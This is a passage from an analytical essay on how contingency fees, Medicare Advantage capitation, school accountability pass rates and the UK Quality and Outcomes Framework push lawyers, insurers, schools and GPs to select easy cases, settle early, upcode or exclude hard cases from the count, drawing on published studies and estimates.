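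Fees vary mostly with the stage a case reaches or the amount recovered. A share that rises at trial covers some of the extra work, but few lawyers seem to set a higher share at the outset for claims that are likely to lose. In New York City they often could not, because the usual third is also the legal maximum. Such limits protect clients from high fees but can leave some of them without a lawyer. Shepherd cites a survey of 965 plaintiffs' lawyers in which both fee limits and caps on damages made lawyers less willing to take malpractice cases.

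When lawyers charge every client the same share, clients with easy cases may also pay too much. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has published estimates that some contingency fees amount to $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and occasionally far more. In Wisconsin, adjusted for the mix of cases, about 8 percent of contingency cases paid the lawyer more than $1,000 an hour, and about 7 percent paid nothing or lost the lawyer money. The median was $167 an hour, compared with $125 for the same lawyers' hourly work.

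### Settling early

Once a lawyer has accepted a case, the fee can still encourage a quick, low settlement. Kritzer gives the example of a claim worth at most $25,000. Settling it for $10,000 after 10 to 20 hours of work, with a 25 percent fee, earns the lawyer $125 to $250 an hour. Winning the full $25,000 at trial after 100 to 150 hours, with a 33 percent fee, earns only $55 to $83 an hour. The client would receive $7,500 from the settlement and about $16,700 from the trial, before expenses.

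Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) argue that this conflict is common because several quick settlements can pay a lawyer as well as one large trial victory, even when the trial looks easy to win. But a trial carries risk for the client. With an even chance of winning, the trial in Kritzer's example is worth only about $8,400 to the client on average, and many people would sensibly take a guaranteed $7,500 instead.

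The faster settlements that Helland and Tabarrok found could therefore mean either that lawyers spared their clients a pointless delay or that they accepted too little. In New York City, 84 percent of cases settled, and Helland and colleagues found that settled and litigated cases recovered almost exactly the same amount on average. These similar averages don't suggest that lawyers who settled gave up large sums, but settled cases may differ from litigated ones.

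Reputation limits how cheaply a lawyer can settle. Insurers have less reason to make a good offer to a lawyer who never goes to trial. Wisconsin lawyers also got about four-fifths of their clients through referrals, community contacts and existing clients, and a client who settled a claim for a broken leg for $3,000 may later hear that a neighbour got much more for a similar injury. But clients rarely pay for a second opinion on an offer, so many must rely on the advice of a lawyer who gains from a quick settlement.

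Kritzer spent time in three law practices and found all three lawyers very conscious of their reputations. One had worked about 300 hours on a case that settled for $60,000 just before trial. After paralegal costs, the lawyer made about $40 an hour, compared with a normal rate of $175. This lawyer had clearly not taken the first low offer, but three lawyers who agreed to let a researcher watch them may not be typical.

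## Attracting healthy members when insurers are paid a fixed sum per person

A contingency-fee lawyer can decline a client, but most health insurers paid by capitation must accept everyone who applies. They still have a reason to attract easy cases, who are members who cost less than the fixed payment, and to avoid hard cases, who cost more.

The largest American example is Medicare Advantage. People entitled to Medicare can stay in the public programme, traditional Medicare, or join a private plan. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. For people in private plans, Medicare instead pays the insurer a sum for each member. It multiplies that sum by a risk score, which depends on the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses, among other things. A score of 1.0 means average expected spending.

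People with the same risk score can differ greatly in what they cost. An insurer can receive $12,000 a year for each of two 75-year-old women with the same diagnoses, even though one costs $4,000 and the other $30,000. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of people in traditional Medicare spend less than the risk-adjusted average, which is about three and a half times the median. An insurer can therefore expect to profit from most members and lose heavily on a few, so it gains a lot if even a few of the costliest choose another plan.

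Insurers don't always have a financial reason to avoid sick members, because the fixed payment can exceed the cost of their care. People with kidney failure are among the most expensive patients in Medicare, but in 2023 Medicare's payments to insurers for them exceeded the insurers' medical costs by 12 percent, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress. MedPAC also found no meaningful tendency for the less expensive kidney patients to join private plans.

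### Plans that put off costly patients

An insurer's drug list sets which medicines a plan covers and how much of the price the member pays. Someone who takes an expensive medicine every month has good reason to check the list before joining, so a strict list can keep that person away without the insurer refusing them. Geruso, Layton and Prinz studied this in *Screening in Contract Design*, a 2019 paper on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, where insurers must accept all applicants.

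The researchers first worked out which patients were unprofitable after risk adjustment and the extra payments that insurers received for very large claims. These two measures removed insurers' reason to avoid most kinds of patient. A minority remained predictably unprofitable, and an insurer could identify them by the classes of drug they took. Marketplace plans covered those drugs less generously than employers' plans did. Either kind of plan might restrict a drug because it costs too much, but an employer's plan has less reason to repel particular patients. Healthy members of a marketplace plan are also poorly protected if they later need one of these drugs.

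An insurer's choice of hospitals can also affect which members it attracts. In *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection* (2022), Shepard studied a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts, where one insurer stopped covering the state's most prestigious and expensive hospitals in 2012. Members who had used those hospitals were much more likely than others to leave the plan. These members were unprofitable even after risk adjustment, partly because they were sicker than their records showed and partly because they went to expensive hospitals for care that others got more cheaply elsewhere. Dropping a hospital can therefore both shed sick people and save money on members who stay and use cheaper hospitals. Some of those who stay may get equally good care there.

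Insurers can use extra benefits to attract healthy people rather than repel sick ones. Cooper and Trivedi (2012) compared 11 Medicare Advantage plans that added gym membership with 11 similar plans that did not. People who joined the first group of plans after the benefit was added were about six percentage points more likely to report very good or excellent health than those who had joined before. The other plans showed little difference. Gym membership may also improve health, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the new members had only just joined.

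Aizawa and Kim found in 2018 that Medicare Advantage insurers targeted both mass advertising and direct mail at more profitable people, and that advertising attracted healthy people more than unhealthy people.

Members can also become unprofitable if they fall ill after joining, and the insurer gains if they leave. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2015 that 17 percent of Medicare Advantage members who used long-term nursing home care moved to traditional Medicare between 2010 and 2011. Only 3 percent of comparable patients moved the other way. Four other studies that MedPAC cites found that departures left insurers with cheaper members. Limited networks and rules requiring approval before treatment could explain why sick people leave. But insurers use both to control spending on everyone, so these departures are weak evidence that any insurer set out to drive sick members away.

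### How MedPAC arrives at $76 billion

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, which is 14 percent more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. It adds up three parts:

| Part of the estimate for 2026 | Effect on payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rates, before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Favourable selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
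| Coding intensity | +4% | +$22 billion |
| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

Favourable selection means that people who join private plans would have cost less in traditional Medicare than their risk scores predict. Nobody can observe what they would have cost, so MedPAC starts by comparing people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. It looks at both groups' spending in the year before the switch, adjusting for risk scores and county. Private insurers can't have influenced those figures, because the people who switched had not yet joined.

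The gap usually narrows as people who spent unusually little one year return towards the average. MedPAC estimates how fast this happens from people who remained in traditional Medicare. It then applies the results to members outside the group it studied, including those who joined a private plan as soon as they qualified for Medicare. It matches them by year of joining, whether they also had Medicaid, and whether they died within the next two years.

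MedPAC estimates that private plans' members would have cost 91 percent of the predicted amount in 2023. If the predicted cost is $10,000 and the true cost would have been $9,100, Medicare pays about 10 percent too much (10,000/9,100 − 1). The effect stayed between 9 and 11 percent from 2015 to 2023, even as private plans' share of Medicare grew.

### Recording more diagnoses

Coding intensity means recording more diagnoses for the same person, which makes a member more profitable without changing who joins or what care anyone receives. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His insurer would receive $10,943 for the year. If staff search his medical records and find that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the payment rises to $12,911.

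Insurers find extra diagnoses by searching medical records, a practice called chart review, and by using health questionnaires. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to do the same, because Medicare mostly pays them by the procedure. The risk model uses these doctors' records to set the payment for each diagnosis, so an insurer that records more diagnoses than they do receives more than the model's designers intended.

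To estimate how much coding raises private plans' risk scores, MedPAC compares their average scores with those in traditional Medicare among people who match on age, sex, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. For 2026, it projects that private plans' scores will be about 10 percent higher. Medicare already cuts those scores by 5.9 percent, the minimum the law requires, which leaves them about 4 percent too high (1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.04).

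The method assumes that people with the same demographics are equally healthy. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges in a conference paper that the method therefore attributes any higher score to coding, even if private plans' members really are sicker. Laboratory results suggest that sicker members are not the main reason for the higher scores. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues, who found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans after adjusting for age and sex. In the data used to set payments, however, Kronick and colleagues found that private plans recorded obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Oseran and colleagues did find more diabetes in private plans.

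Many of the extra diagnoses are genuine conditions that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have bothered to record, but others lack support. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that federal auditors found two plans, one run by Humana and one by UnitedHealthcare, had often exaggerated members' needs and been overpaid almost $180 million over two years.

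Insurers differ widely in how intensively they code diagnoses. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that coding raised risk scores by 3.4 to 12.7 percent at the eight largest insurers in 2014. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates that insurers gained $33 billion in extra revenue from coding in 2021, 42 percent of which went to UnitedHealth. A uniform cut in risk scores is therefore too large for some insurers and far too small for others.

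### The dispute over coding

Medicare's own analysts appear to disagree with MedPAC. Albanese and colleagues at CMS estimated that coding would raise payments by only 1.5 to 2.0 percent after the 5.9 percent cut. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum from the insurer-allied advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, contrasts this estimate with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10 percent and concludes that MedPAC's method has major flaws.

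The two figures are based on different payment rules. Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare phased in a new risk model that removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily use to raise payments. Albanese and colleagues calculated how much coding would have added to payments in 2022 if the new model had already applied. For the model actually in use that year, they estimated 10 percent, as did MedPAC, whose method they used.

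The real difference is between the analysts' estimate of 2 percent or less and MedPAC's 4 percent for 2026. KFF regards these as consistent, because coding tends to grow each year and the analysts stopped at 2022. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, add that the lower figure assumes insurers would not change how they code under the new model. Insurers had good reason to do so, so the figure is probably too low for 2026.

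Critics have a stronger argument when they say that MedPAC's projections are uncertain. In March 2025 MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay 20 percent too much that year, and a year later it reduced the figure to 17 percent, almost entirely because it had lowered its estimate of coding. Nearly half of the reduction came from the new risk model, which curbed coding more than MedPAC expected, and nearly half came from slower growth in coding. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, makes a weaker argument in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), which treats CMS's decision to keep the cut at 5.9 percent as a rebuttal of MedPAC. But CMS has never cut by more than the legal minimum, even in 2022, a year for which its own staff later put the excess at 10 percent.

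From 2027, Medicare will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers cannot link to a visit, and it expects this to lower payments by 1.5 percent. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022. Insurers may also manage to link more reviews to visits.

### The dispute over selection

Selection accounts for more of the money, and disagreement about it is harder to settle. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, estimate that selection raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 percent in 2020–2022. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method for the same years, they got 8.2 to 8.8 percent. All of them work for Humana, a large Medicare Advantage insurer.

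Their objection is reasonable, because only about a third of private plans' members are the switchers MedPAC studies, and the rest may be different. Bozzi and colleagues used insurers' records of members' care, priced it at traditional Medicare's rates, and compared switchers with everyone else. The others cost more relative to their risk scores than switchers did, particularly at younger ages, which lowered the estimate.

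However, these records can be incomplete, and they describe care after people joined, when the insurer was already managing their treatment and recording their diagnoses. Bozzi and colleagues adjusted for the type of plan but accept that they could not fully separate selection from the effects of what insurers do. MedPAC avoids this problem for switchers but has to rely on outside evidence for everyone else. Two recent studies of people's spending before they turned 65 or otherwise qualified for Medicare found even stronger favourable selection among those who went straight into private plans.

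A study by the data company Inovalon, supported by the insurers' trade group AHIP, concluded that private plans attract costlier people than traditional Medicare does. It followed 10,287 people who joined a private plan around their 65th birthday and stayed for two years. An article in Health Affairs Forefront objects that such a group cannot represent 35 million members, many of them older or disabled. The objection is sound, although one of the article's two authors is a former vice chair of MedPAC and both helped write an earlier study that found favourable selection.

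The Congressional Budget Office reviewed the research and estimated that federal spending on a person rises by roughly 15 percent if they move to a private plan, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). MedPAC's estimate is close, at 14 percent, though both agencies draw on much of the same literature.

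Even on the lower estimates, Medicare would overpay private plans by about $32 billion to $39 billion in 2026. Traditional Medicare would have spent about $540 billion on the plans' members that year. Selection would add $26 billion to $31 billion at Humana's rates, and coding would add $8 billion to $11 billion at the Medicare analysts' rates. The overpayment estimate leaves MedPAC's other figure unchanged. It is only a rough lower figure because the rates come from 2020–2022.

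### Selection that insurers do not cause

MedPAC's $57 billion does not measure what insurers do to attract healthy people, because favourable selection would occur even if no insurer tried to produce it. Some people rarely see a doctor whatever their health, and a plan with few hospitals and low premiums suits them. Others stay in traditional Medicare to keep seeing a particular specialist. Many people in traditional Medicare also buy extra insurance that covers their share of the bills, which tends to make them use more care.

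MedPAC says it often cannot separate these causes with the available data. The studies of drug lists and hospital networks isolate the effect of plan design, but they come from other insurance markets. The gym study comes from Medicare Advantage but covers only 11 plans that added the benefit. Brown and colleagues found that after Medicare adjusted payments for diagnoses, the kind of people insurers profited from enrolling changed. That fits deliberate selection but could also reflect people's own choices. No study here supports an estimate of how much of the $57 billion is due to insurers.

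Medicare overpays by the same amount whatever the cause, and it could correct the overpayment by lowering its rates. Lower rates alone would not help a patient whose medicine is missing from every plan's drug list, because that patient would still cost each insurer more than the insurer is paid.

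## Concentrating on pupils near the pass mark and removing others from the test

Most publicly funded schools, like Medicare Advantage insurers, must accept anyone entitled to join. The schools still decide which pupils get the most help, and under some rules they can influence whose scores count.

Many governments judge a school by its pass rate, the share of its pupils who reach a set score. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, made this the rule throughout the United States. States had to test pupils in reading and maths, define a "proficient" score, and penalise schools where too few pupils reached it. These schools might have to let pupils transfer, and those that kept failing could be completely restructured.

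### Why borderline pupils matter most

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and each pupil's score varies by chance on the day, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A teacher has time to give one pupil extra help, which would raise that pupil's expected score by 4 points.

| Expected score without help | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
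| 57 | 27% | 58% |
| 80 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

All three pupils would learn the same amount from the help, but only the one expected to score 57 would noticeably raise the school's pass rate. The pupil expected to score 40 stays in the classroom and gets less of the teacher's time, which is a form of skimping.

This practice is called educational triage, after the sorting of casualties in an emergency. *Below the bubble*, by the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings, describes an urban elementary school in Texas where teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were close to passing. Elsewhere she quotes a consultant who told teachers to mark pupils green if they would definitely pass, yellow if they could pass with a little help, and red if they had no chance or their scores did not count. The consultant told teachers to concentrate on the yellow pupils, who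 would bring "the biggest return on your investment".

Her account shows that some teachers deliberately sorted pupils. It covers only one school, so it doesn't show how common the practice was or how much the pupils marked red lost as a result.

### Two reforms in Chicago

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach measured the effect on test scores in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). The first reform they studied was Chicago's own system, introduced in 1996. It put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and it made pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade reach a minimum score before moving up. The second reform came in 2002, when the Illinois state test began to count under No Child Left Behind.

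For the 2002 reform, Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth graders who took the state test that year with fifth graders who took it in 2001, when much less depended on it. Both groups had taken the state test in third grade, so the researchers could divide pupils into ten bands by their earlier scores and compare those who had started at the same level. They made a similar comparison for the 1996 reform, using pupils tested in 1996 and 1998.

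After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range scored higher than similar pupils had before. The gains were around a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The lowest-scoring fifth did not gain in either subject, and the evidence for the highest scorers was mixed.

Differences between cohorts could also come from other changes in the same years, such as in the curriculum or the pupils' motivation. But any other cause would have to help pupils in the middle and not those at the bottom, on two different tests six years apart, so pass marks are a simpler explanation.

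Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, also studied the 1996 reform but found that low achievers gained slightly more in maths and reading than classmates in schools of a similar standard. The promotion rule may explain some of the difference from Neal and Schanzenbach's results, because it gave weak pupils in certain grades a separate, lower mark to reach. Jacob also found that low achievers gained significantly less than others in science and social studies, which did not count. Schools may have helped these pupils in maths and reading partly by taking time from other subjects.

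### Studies that found little or no triage

In *Accountability Incentives*, published in Education Next, Matthew Springer reports finding no sign that schools in one western state concentrated on pupils near the pass mark at the expense of others. He studied 300,000 pupils and compared their maths gains within each school year from 2002–03 to 2004–05. The state tested pupils every autumn and spring, and within days of the autumn test it sent schools a projection of each pupil's spring score, so teachers knew who was on the borderline. In schools that had failed the federal standard the year before, the weakest pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the pass mark. Pupils already above the mark did not lose ground.

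Springer's method could have missed triage that every school practised equally. He compared each pupil's gain with the gains of pupils across the state who had similar autumn scores, so a shift common to all schools would cancel out. His result is better evidence that failing schools did no more triage than others than that schools did none at all.

Dale Ballou and Springer avoided this problem in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017), which covers several states. While the law was being phased in, states had some choice over which grades counted towards a school's result, so Ballou and Springer could compare the spread of maths scores in a grade before and after it began to count. In general, they found no evidence that borderline pupils gained at the expense of much weaker ones. They found some signs of losses among the strongest pupils, but these were inconsistent.

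These results probably conflict with Chicago's partly because the weakest pupils were at different distances from the pass mark. In the state Springer studied, between 53 and 90 percent of pupils were proficient in maths, depending on the grade and year. Most of the state was white and rural, and its schools were small. A weak pupil there may have been within reach of the mark, while many in Chicago were not. "Low-performing" can therefore refer to yellow pupils in one study and red pupils in another.

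Schools also had reasons to look beyond the current year. No Child Left Behind required every pupil to be proficient by 2014, and a third grader far below the mark would be tested again in fourth grade. This gave principals who expected to stay some reason to start helping that child early, but they had much less reason if they expected the school to close unless its results improved at once.

Teachers can't always limit their help to particular pupils. Moving an hour from art to maths or using a better textbook affects the whole class. A school might tutor its borderline pupils after hours and still raise the weakest pupils' scores by improving ordinary lessons. Booher-Jennings would find triage in that school, and Springer would not. On the present evidence, triage happened in some schools under heavy pressure but was not a general result of the law.

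### Moving pupils into special education

A school can also raise its pass rate by leaving out pupils who would probably fail. In Florida, a school's results excluded the scores of pupils in most disability categories. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, before and after the state introduced a new test in 1996–97. They used 4.3 million yearly records and compared each pupil with the same pupil in other years. Before adjusting for existing trends, they found that a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category rose by 5.6 percentage points after the new test was introduced. When they adjusted for a time trend, the rise was about 1 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for those poor enough to receive free lunches.

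The estimate for poorer pupils looks too high, because the share of them in exempt categories was already rising before the test. That share averaged 9.6 percent in the five years before the test and 12.0 percent in the three years after. In the two counties with the best data, allowing separate trends for richer and poorer pupils cut the extra effect on poorer pupils from 3.4 points to 1.6.

The timing within pupils' school careers is more convincing. Fourth grade was the first in which the scores counted. Before the new test, 3.3 percent of poorer third graders who had no exempt disability acquired one by fourth grade, and afterwards 3.8 percent did. The figure for better-off pupils stayed at 1.9 percent, and the rates between other elementary grades hardly changed. The effect is small, about five extra pupils in every thousand, but it appears where the incentive was strongest.

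*Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) provides a sharper test, using schools in Texas. To earn a given rating in the 1990s, a school needed a high enough pass rate among all its pupils and also separately among its white, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils. The weakest group could therefore keep the whole school's rating down. The state did not count pupils in these pass rates if they were in special education, had taken the test in Spanish, had recently moved to the district or were absent on the day.

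Cullen and Reback compared groups within the same school. In years when Black pupils were lagging behind their schoolmates, schools exempted up to 14 percent more of them than they otherwise would have. The increase for Hispanic pupils was up to 7 percent. These increases are proportional, so a school that would normally have exempted 10 percent of its Black pupils exempted at most about 11.4 percent. The separate targets were meant to stop schools from neglecting any group, but schools could also use them to identify which pupils to exempt.

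In a second test, a strong incentive to exempt more pupils made a school 11 percent more likely to increase the exempt share from one year to the next. This seemed to result from special-education placements and absences. Cullen and Reback call the gaming moderate, which seems right. Black pupils' average pass rate in maths rose from 41 to 73 percent between 1994 and 1998, while the overall exemption rate rose until 1995 and then fell. Exemptions can hardly explain most of that improvement.

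Moving to special education can help a pupil. American schools spent nearly twice as much on each pupil in it as on other pupils, and some children who moved may have needed the help for years. But a school that chooses pupils for special education by their likely test scores will place some who would do better in ordinary classes, and it may fill places that others need.

### What happened when Texas counted everyone

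In 1999 Texas began to include the scores of special-education pupils who took the regular test. A committee of parents and school staff could still exempt a pupil from taking it. In *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi compared schools with many and few special-education pupils, before and after the change. For each additional 10 percentage points of pupils in special education, the share of those pupils who took the test fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Schools removed the pupils with the lowest past scores first. Average scores among special-education pupils rose, but Choi found no improvement when following the same pupils over time.

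The pupils seem to have suffered later. At high schools where the share of pupils in special education was 10 percentage points higher, those pupils became 0.7 points less likely to graduate and 1.2 points less likely to have a job between the ages of 25 and 29. Choi suggests that pupils were more likely to drop out if their high school kept them out of the exit exam. The long-term figures are less certain than the fall in test-taking, which was immediate and large, because schools with many special-education pupils may also have been changing in other ways.

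In 2001 Texas banned most of these exemptions, but it also introduced an alternative test for special-education pupils that did not count towards the ratings. Schools could give their weakest pupils that test instead, and Choi finds that the ban made no real difference.

### Suspensions and repeated grades

A school can also keep a pupil from taking the test by suspending them on test day. David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents in which exactly two pupils were suspended, across 504 Florida schools. In 60 percent of them, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Comparing two pupils in the same incident removes much of the difference in what they did, though one may still have behaved worse.

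Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that schools gave low scorers longer suspensions than high scorers throughout the year, but that the gap grew substantially around the test, and only in grades where the scores mattered. Low scorers were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and high scorers for 1.91. Jay Greene, another researcher who had studied Florida's tests, accepted the study as valid but thought the effects relatively minimal. A difference of half a day could keep few pupils from a test, especially if the school offered another sitting. The wider gap is still hard to explain as ordinary discipline, because misbehavior around the time of the test is no worse in a tested grade than in an untested one.

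Holding a pupil back delays a low score instead of removing it. Jacob found that Chicago schools placed more pupils in special education and held back more in the grades before those with a promotion test. Repeating a grade may have helped some of those held back, and it postponed a test that they would probably have failed.

In Texas, high school pupils took their main test in tenth grade, so a pupil who repeated ninth grade did not count toward the school's results that year, and one who then dropped out never did. Heilig and Darling-Hammond's *Accountability Texas-style* (2008) reports sharp increases in the number of ninth graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school. But Cullen and Reback cite a 2001 study by Martin Carnoy and colleagues showing that minority pupils had been repeating ninth grade more often even before the ratings began, so the ratings did not start the trend,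 though they may have added to it.

### Pupils who leave school rolls in England

English pupils take their main exams, GCSEs, at the end of Year 11, when they are about 16. A school's published results cover the pupils on its roll in January of that year, so a pupil who leaves in December does not count. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, calls it off-rolling when a school, mainly for its own benefit, removes a pupil without a formal exclusion or presses the parents to withdraw the child.

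Ofsted reported in 2018 that more than 19,000 pupils, about 4 percent of the year group, had left their school between January of Year 10 and January of Year 11. About half of them did not reappear at another state school. Of those who left, 30 percent had special educational needs, compared with 13 percent of all pupils.

These figures give an upper limit for off-rolling in that year. The true number is probably much lower, because families also move house or choose home education, and some pupils transfer to a private school or a college that suits them better. A school that presses a parent to withdraw a child is unlikely to record that it did so. Off-rolling could explain why pupils with special needs are overrepresented, but so could the unhappiness of many of them at schools that served them badly. No evidence from England is as good as Cullen and Reback's comparison, in which the school's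 incentive changed from one year to the next.

### Judging schools on growth

A growth measure compares each pupil's score with what pupils who started from the same level usually achieve. In the earlier example, 4 extra points would count equally whether the pupil was expected to score 40, 57 or 80, so the school would no longer have a reason to favour the pupil expected to score 57.

The best American evidence on the change comes from North Carolina, which judged schools by both pass rates and growth. Helen Ladd and Douglas Lauen followed pupils there for ten years in *Status versus Growth* (2010). Schools that failed either standard then raised the scores of pupils below the pass mark, most clearly in maths, with little or no sign that they ignored the weakest. Pressure to raise the pass rate lowered the reading scores of stronger pupils, and their losses outweighed the gains at the bottom.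 Pressure to raise growth did not have this effect, so in North Carolina the growth measure mainly protected pupils who were already sure to pass.

Florida began basing rewards on improvement in 2002. A state spokeswoman told Education Week that keeping low achievers away from the test would therefore no longer help a school. This is only partly true. A low scorer who improves quickly now helps the school, but one who is likely to improve slowly, perhaps because of illness or trouble at home, still lowers its average improvement.

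Most American systems now mix the two approaches. Texas rates schools from A to F, taking account of how many pupils meet the standard, how much they progress, and how the school compares with others that have a similar share of low-income pupils, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A string of F grades can lead the state to take over a district, as it has moved to do in Fort Worth. A school close to an F therefore still has reason to care about the pass mark.

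Until 2016, England's main measure of schools was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above, including English and maths. Simon Burgess and colleagues found in 2005 that judging schools by pass rates had reduced the progress of very low-ability pupils. The replacement, Progress 8, adds up a pupil's grades in eight subjects, with English and maths counting double, and subtracts the average total for pupils with the same results at the end of primary school. Dividing the difference by ten gives the pupil's score, and the school's score is the average of its pupils' scores.

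Progress 8 counts every one-grade improvement equally, whether from an F to an E or from a D to a C. But it gave schools a much stronger reason to remove some pupils. Under the old measure, a pupil who stopped attending and sat no exams lowered the school's score by exactly as much as one who narrowly missed a C. Under Progress 8, if similar pupils average 40 points, the absent pupil scores −4. Six such pupils in a year group of 150 would lower the school's score by 0.16, enough to cancel the gain from raising every other pupil by about a sixth of a grade in each subject.

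Since 2018 the government has limited how far below zero a single pupil's score can go, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it. The 19,000 pupils in Ofsted's count would have taken their exams in 2017, a year after Progress 8 became the main measure, so the switch to Progress 8 did not stop pupils from leaving before they counted. It is unknown whether the switch made off-rolling more or less common. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, has suggested counting each pupil at every school they attended, in proportion to the time spent there, so that a school could not avoid a poor result by losing the pupil in December.

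Growth measures also leave schools some reason to prefer better-off pupils. Progress 8 takes no account of family background, and George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein showed in 2019 that many schools' apparent performance changes greatly once background is included. Some experiments have instead paid teachers according to each pupil's rank among similar pupils.

A growth measure also needs an earlier score, and England cancelled its primary school tests in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The government therefore could not calculate Progress 8 for pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 and 2026. The tables published for those two years showed schools' exam results, including the share of pupils who reached a set grade in English and maths, but did not account for pupils' starting points.

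## Excluding patients from the count in UK general practice

Family doctors in the United Kingdom can openly exclude patients from their results because their contract allows it, unlike the American schools that found ways to keep weak pupils out of theirs.

### How the Quality and Outcomes Framework pays

The National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework in April 2004, in about 10,000 general practices at once and without a trial. The framework determined about a quarter of the income of general practitioners (GPs), according to *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2007). An average practice of four GPs could earn around £130,000 in 2005/06 by meeting every target.

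About half of the money depended on clinical indicators, most of them in the form of a ratio:

score = N / (P − E)

P is the number of patients the practice reports as having a disease, E is the number it excludes as unsuitable for the indicator, and N is the number for whom it meets the target.

In the first years, a practice earned nothing for a score of 25 percent or less. Above that, payment rose in a straight line until the score reached an upper threshold, which ranged from 50 to 90 percent. One indicator, for example, covered heart disease patients with blood pressure of 150/90 or lower. It was worth 19 points to a practice that scored 70 percent or more, and half as many to one that scored 47.5 percent.

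### The permitted reasons

Leaving a patient out was called exception reporting. The 2005 rules allowed it on nine grounds:

- The patient has not come for a review after at least three invitations in twelve months.
- A review would be inappropriate, for instance because the patient is dying or extremely frail.
- The patient has only recently joined the practice or received the diagnosis.
- The patient takes the highest dose they can tolerate and still misses the target.
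- The drug is unsuitable, for instance because of an allergy.
- The patient has tried the drug and could not tolerate it.
- The patient does not agree to the test or treatment, which the rules call informed dissent.
- Another illness makes the treatment inappropriate, as liver disease can for lowering cholesterol.
- The necessary test or specialist service is unavailable.

Without these exceptions, the scheme would pay doctors to over-treat. Suppose a frail woman of 88 has fallen twice since her doctor last increased her blood pressure tablets. A practice below the upper threshold would earn more if the doctor increased them again. A patient who thought about a treatment and refused it would also cost the practice money, so the doctor would have a reason to press him to accept it or to hope that he registered elsewhere. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012) report in *Exempting dissenting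 patients from pay for performance schemes* that some Californian practices forced uncooperative patients off their lists under a similar scheme. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* describes exception reporting as a way to stop doctors from selecting healthy, uncomplicated patients.

Upper thresholds below 100 percent also give some protection, because a practice can earn full pay even if a few patients miss the target. But this helps only in practices that reach the threshold.

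### From 72 percent to 90 percent

Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and gets 72 of them to the target blood pressure, for a score of 72 percent. If it excludes 20 of the other 28 from the count, its score rises to 72 out of 80, or 90 percent, without any change in patients' care.

Suppose also that the indicator is worth 20 points and has thresholds of 25 and 90 percent. At the 2005/06 price of £124.60 a point, the exceptions would raise an average-sized practice's pay for it from about £1,800 to £2,490. Without the exceptions, the practice would have to bring 18 more patients to target to earn the same amount.

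Excepting a patient, which means excluding them from the count, can pay a practice almost as much as treating one. If a practice has successfully treated 72 of its 100 patients, treating one more would raise its score from 72 to 73 percent, while excepting one of the others would raise it to 72.7 percent. The gain from an exception is roughly the gain from a successful treatment multiplied by the current score, so the two are nearly equal when the score is high.

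The practice could also reach 90 percent by never reporting that the 20 patients had high blood pressure. This would pay less, because the price of a point rises with the square root of the share of patients reported to have the disease. Reporting a fifth fewer patients would cut the price by about 11 percent, leaving the practice with about £2,230. A practice already above the upper threshold has an incentive to report more patients, because doing so raises its price per point and a slightly lower score does not reduce its pay.

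### Exceptions and disease reports in Scotland

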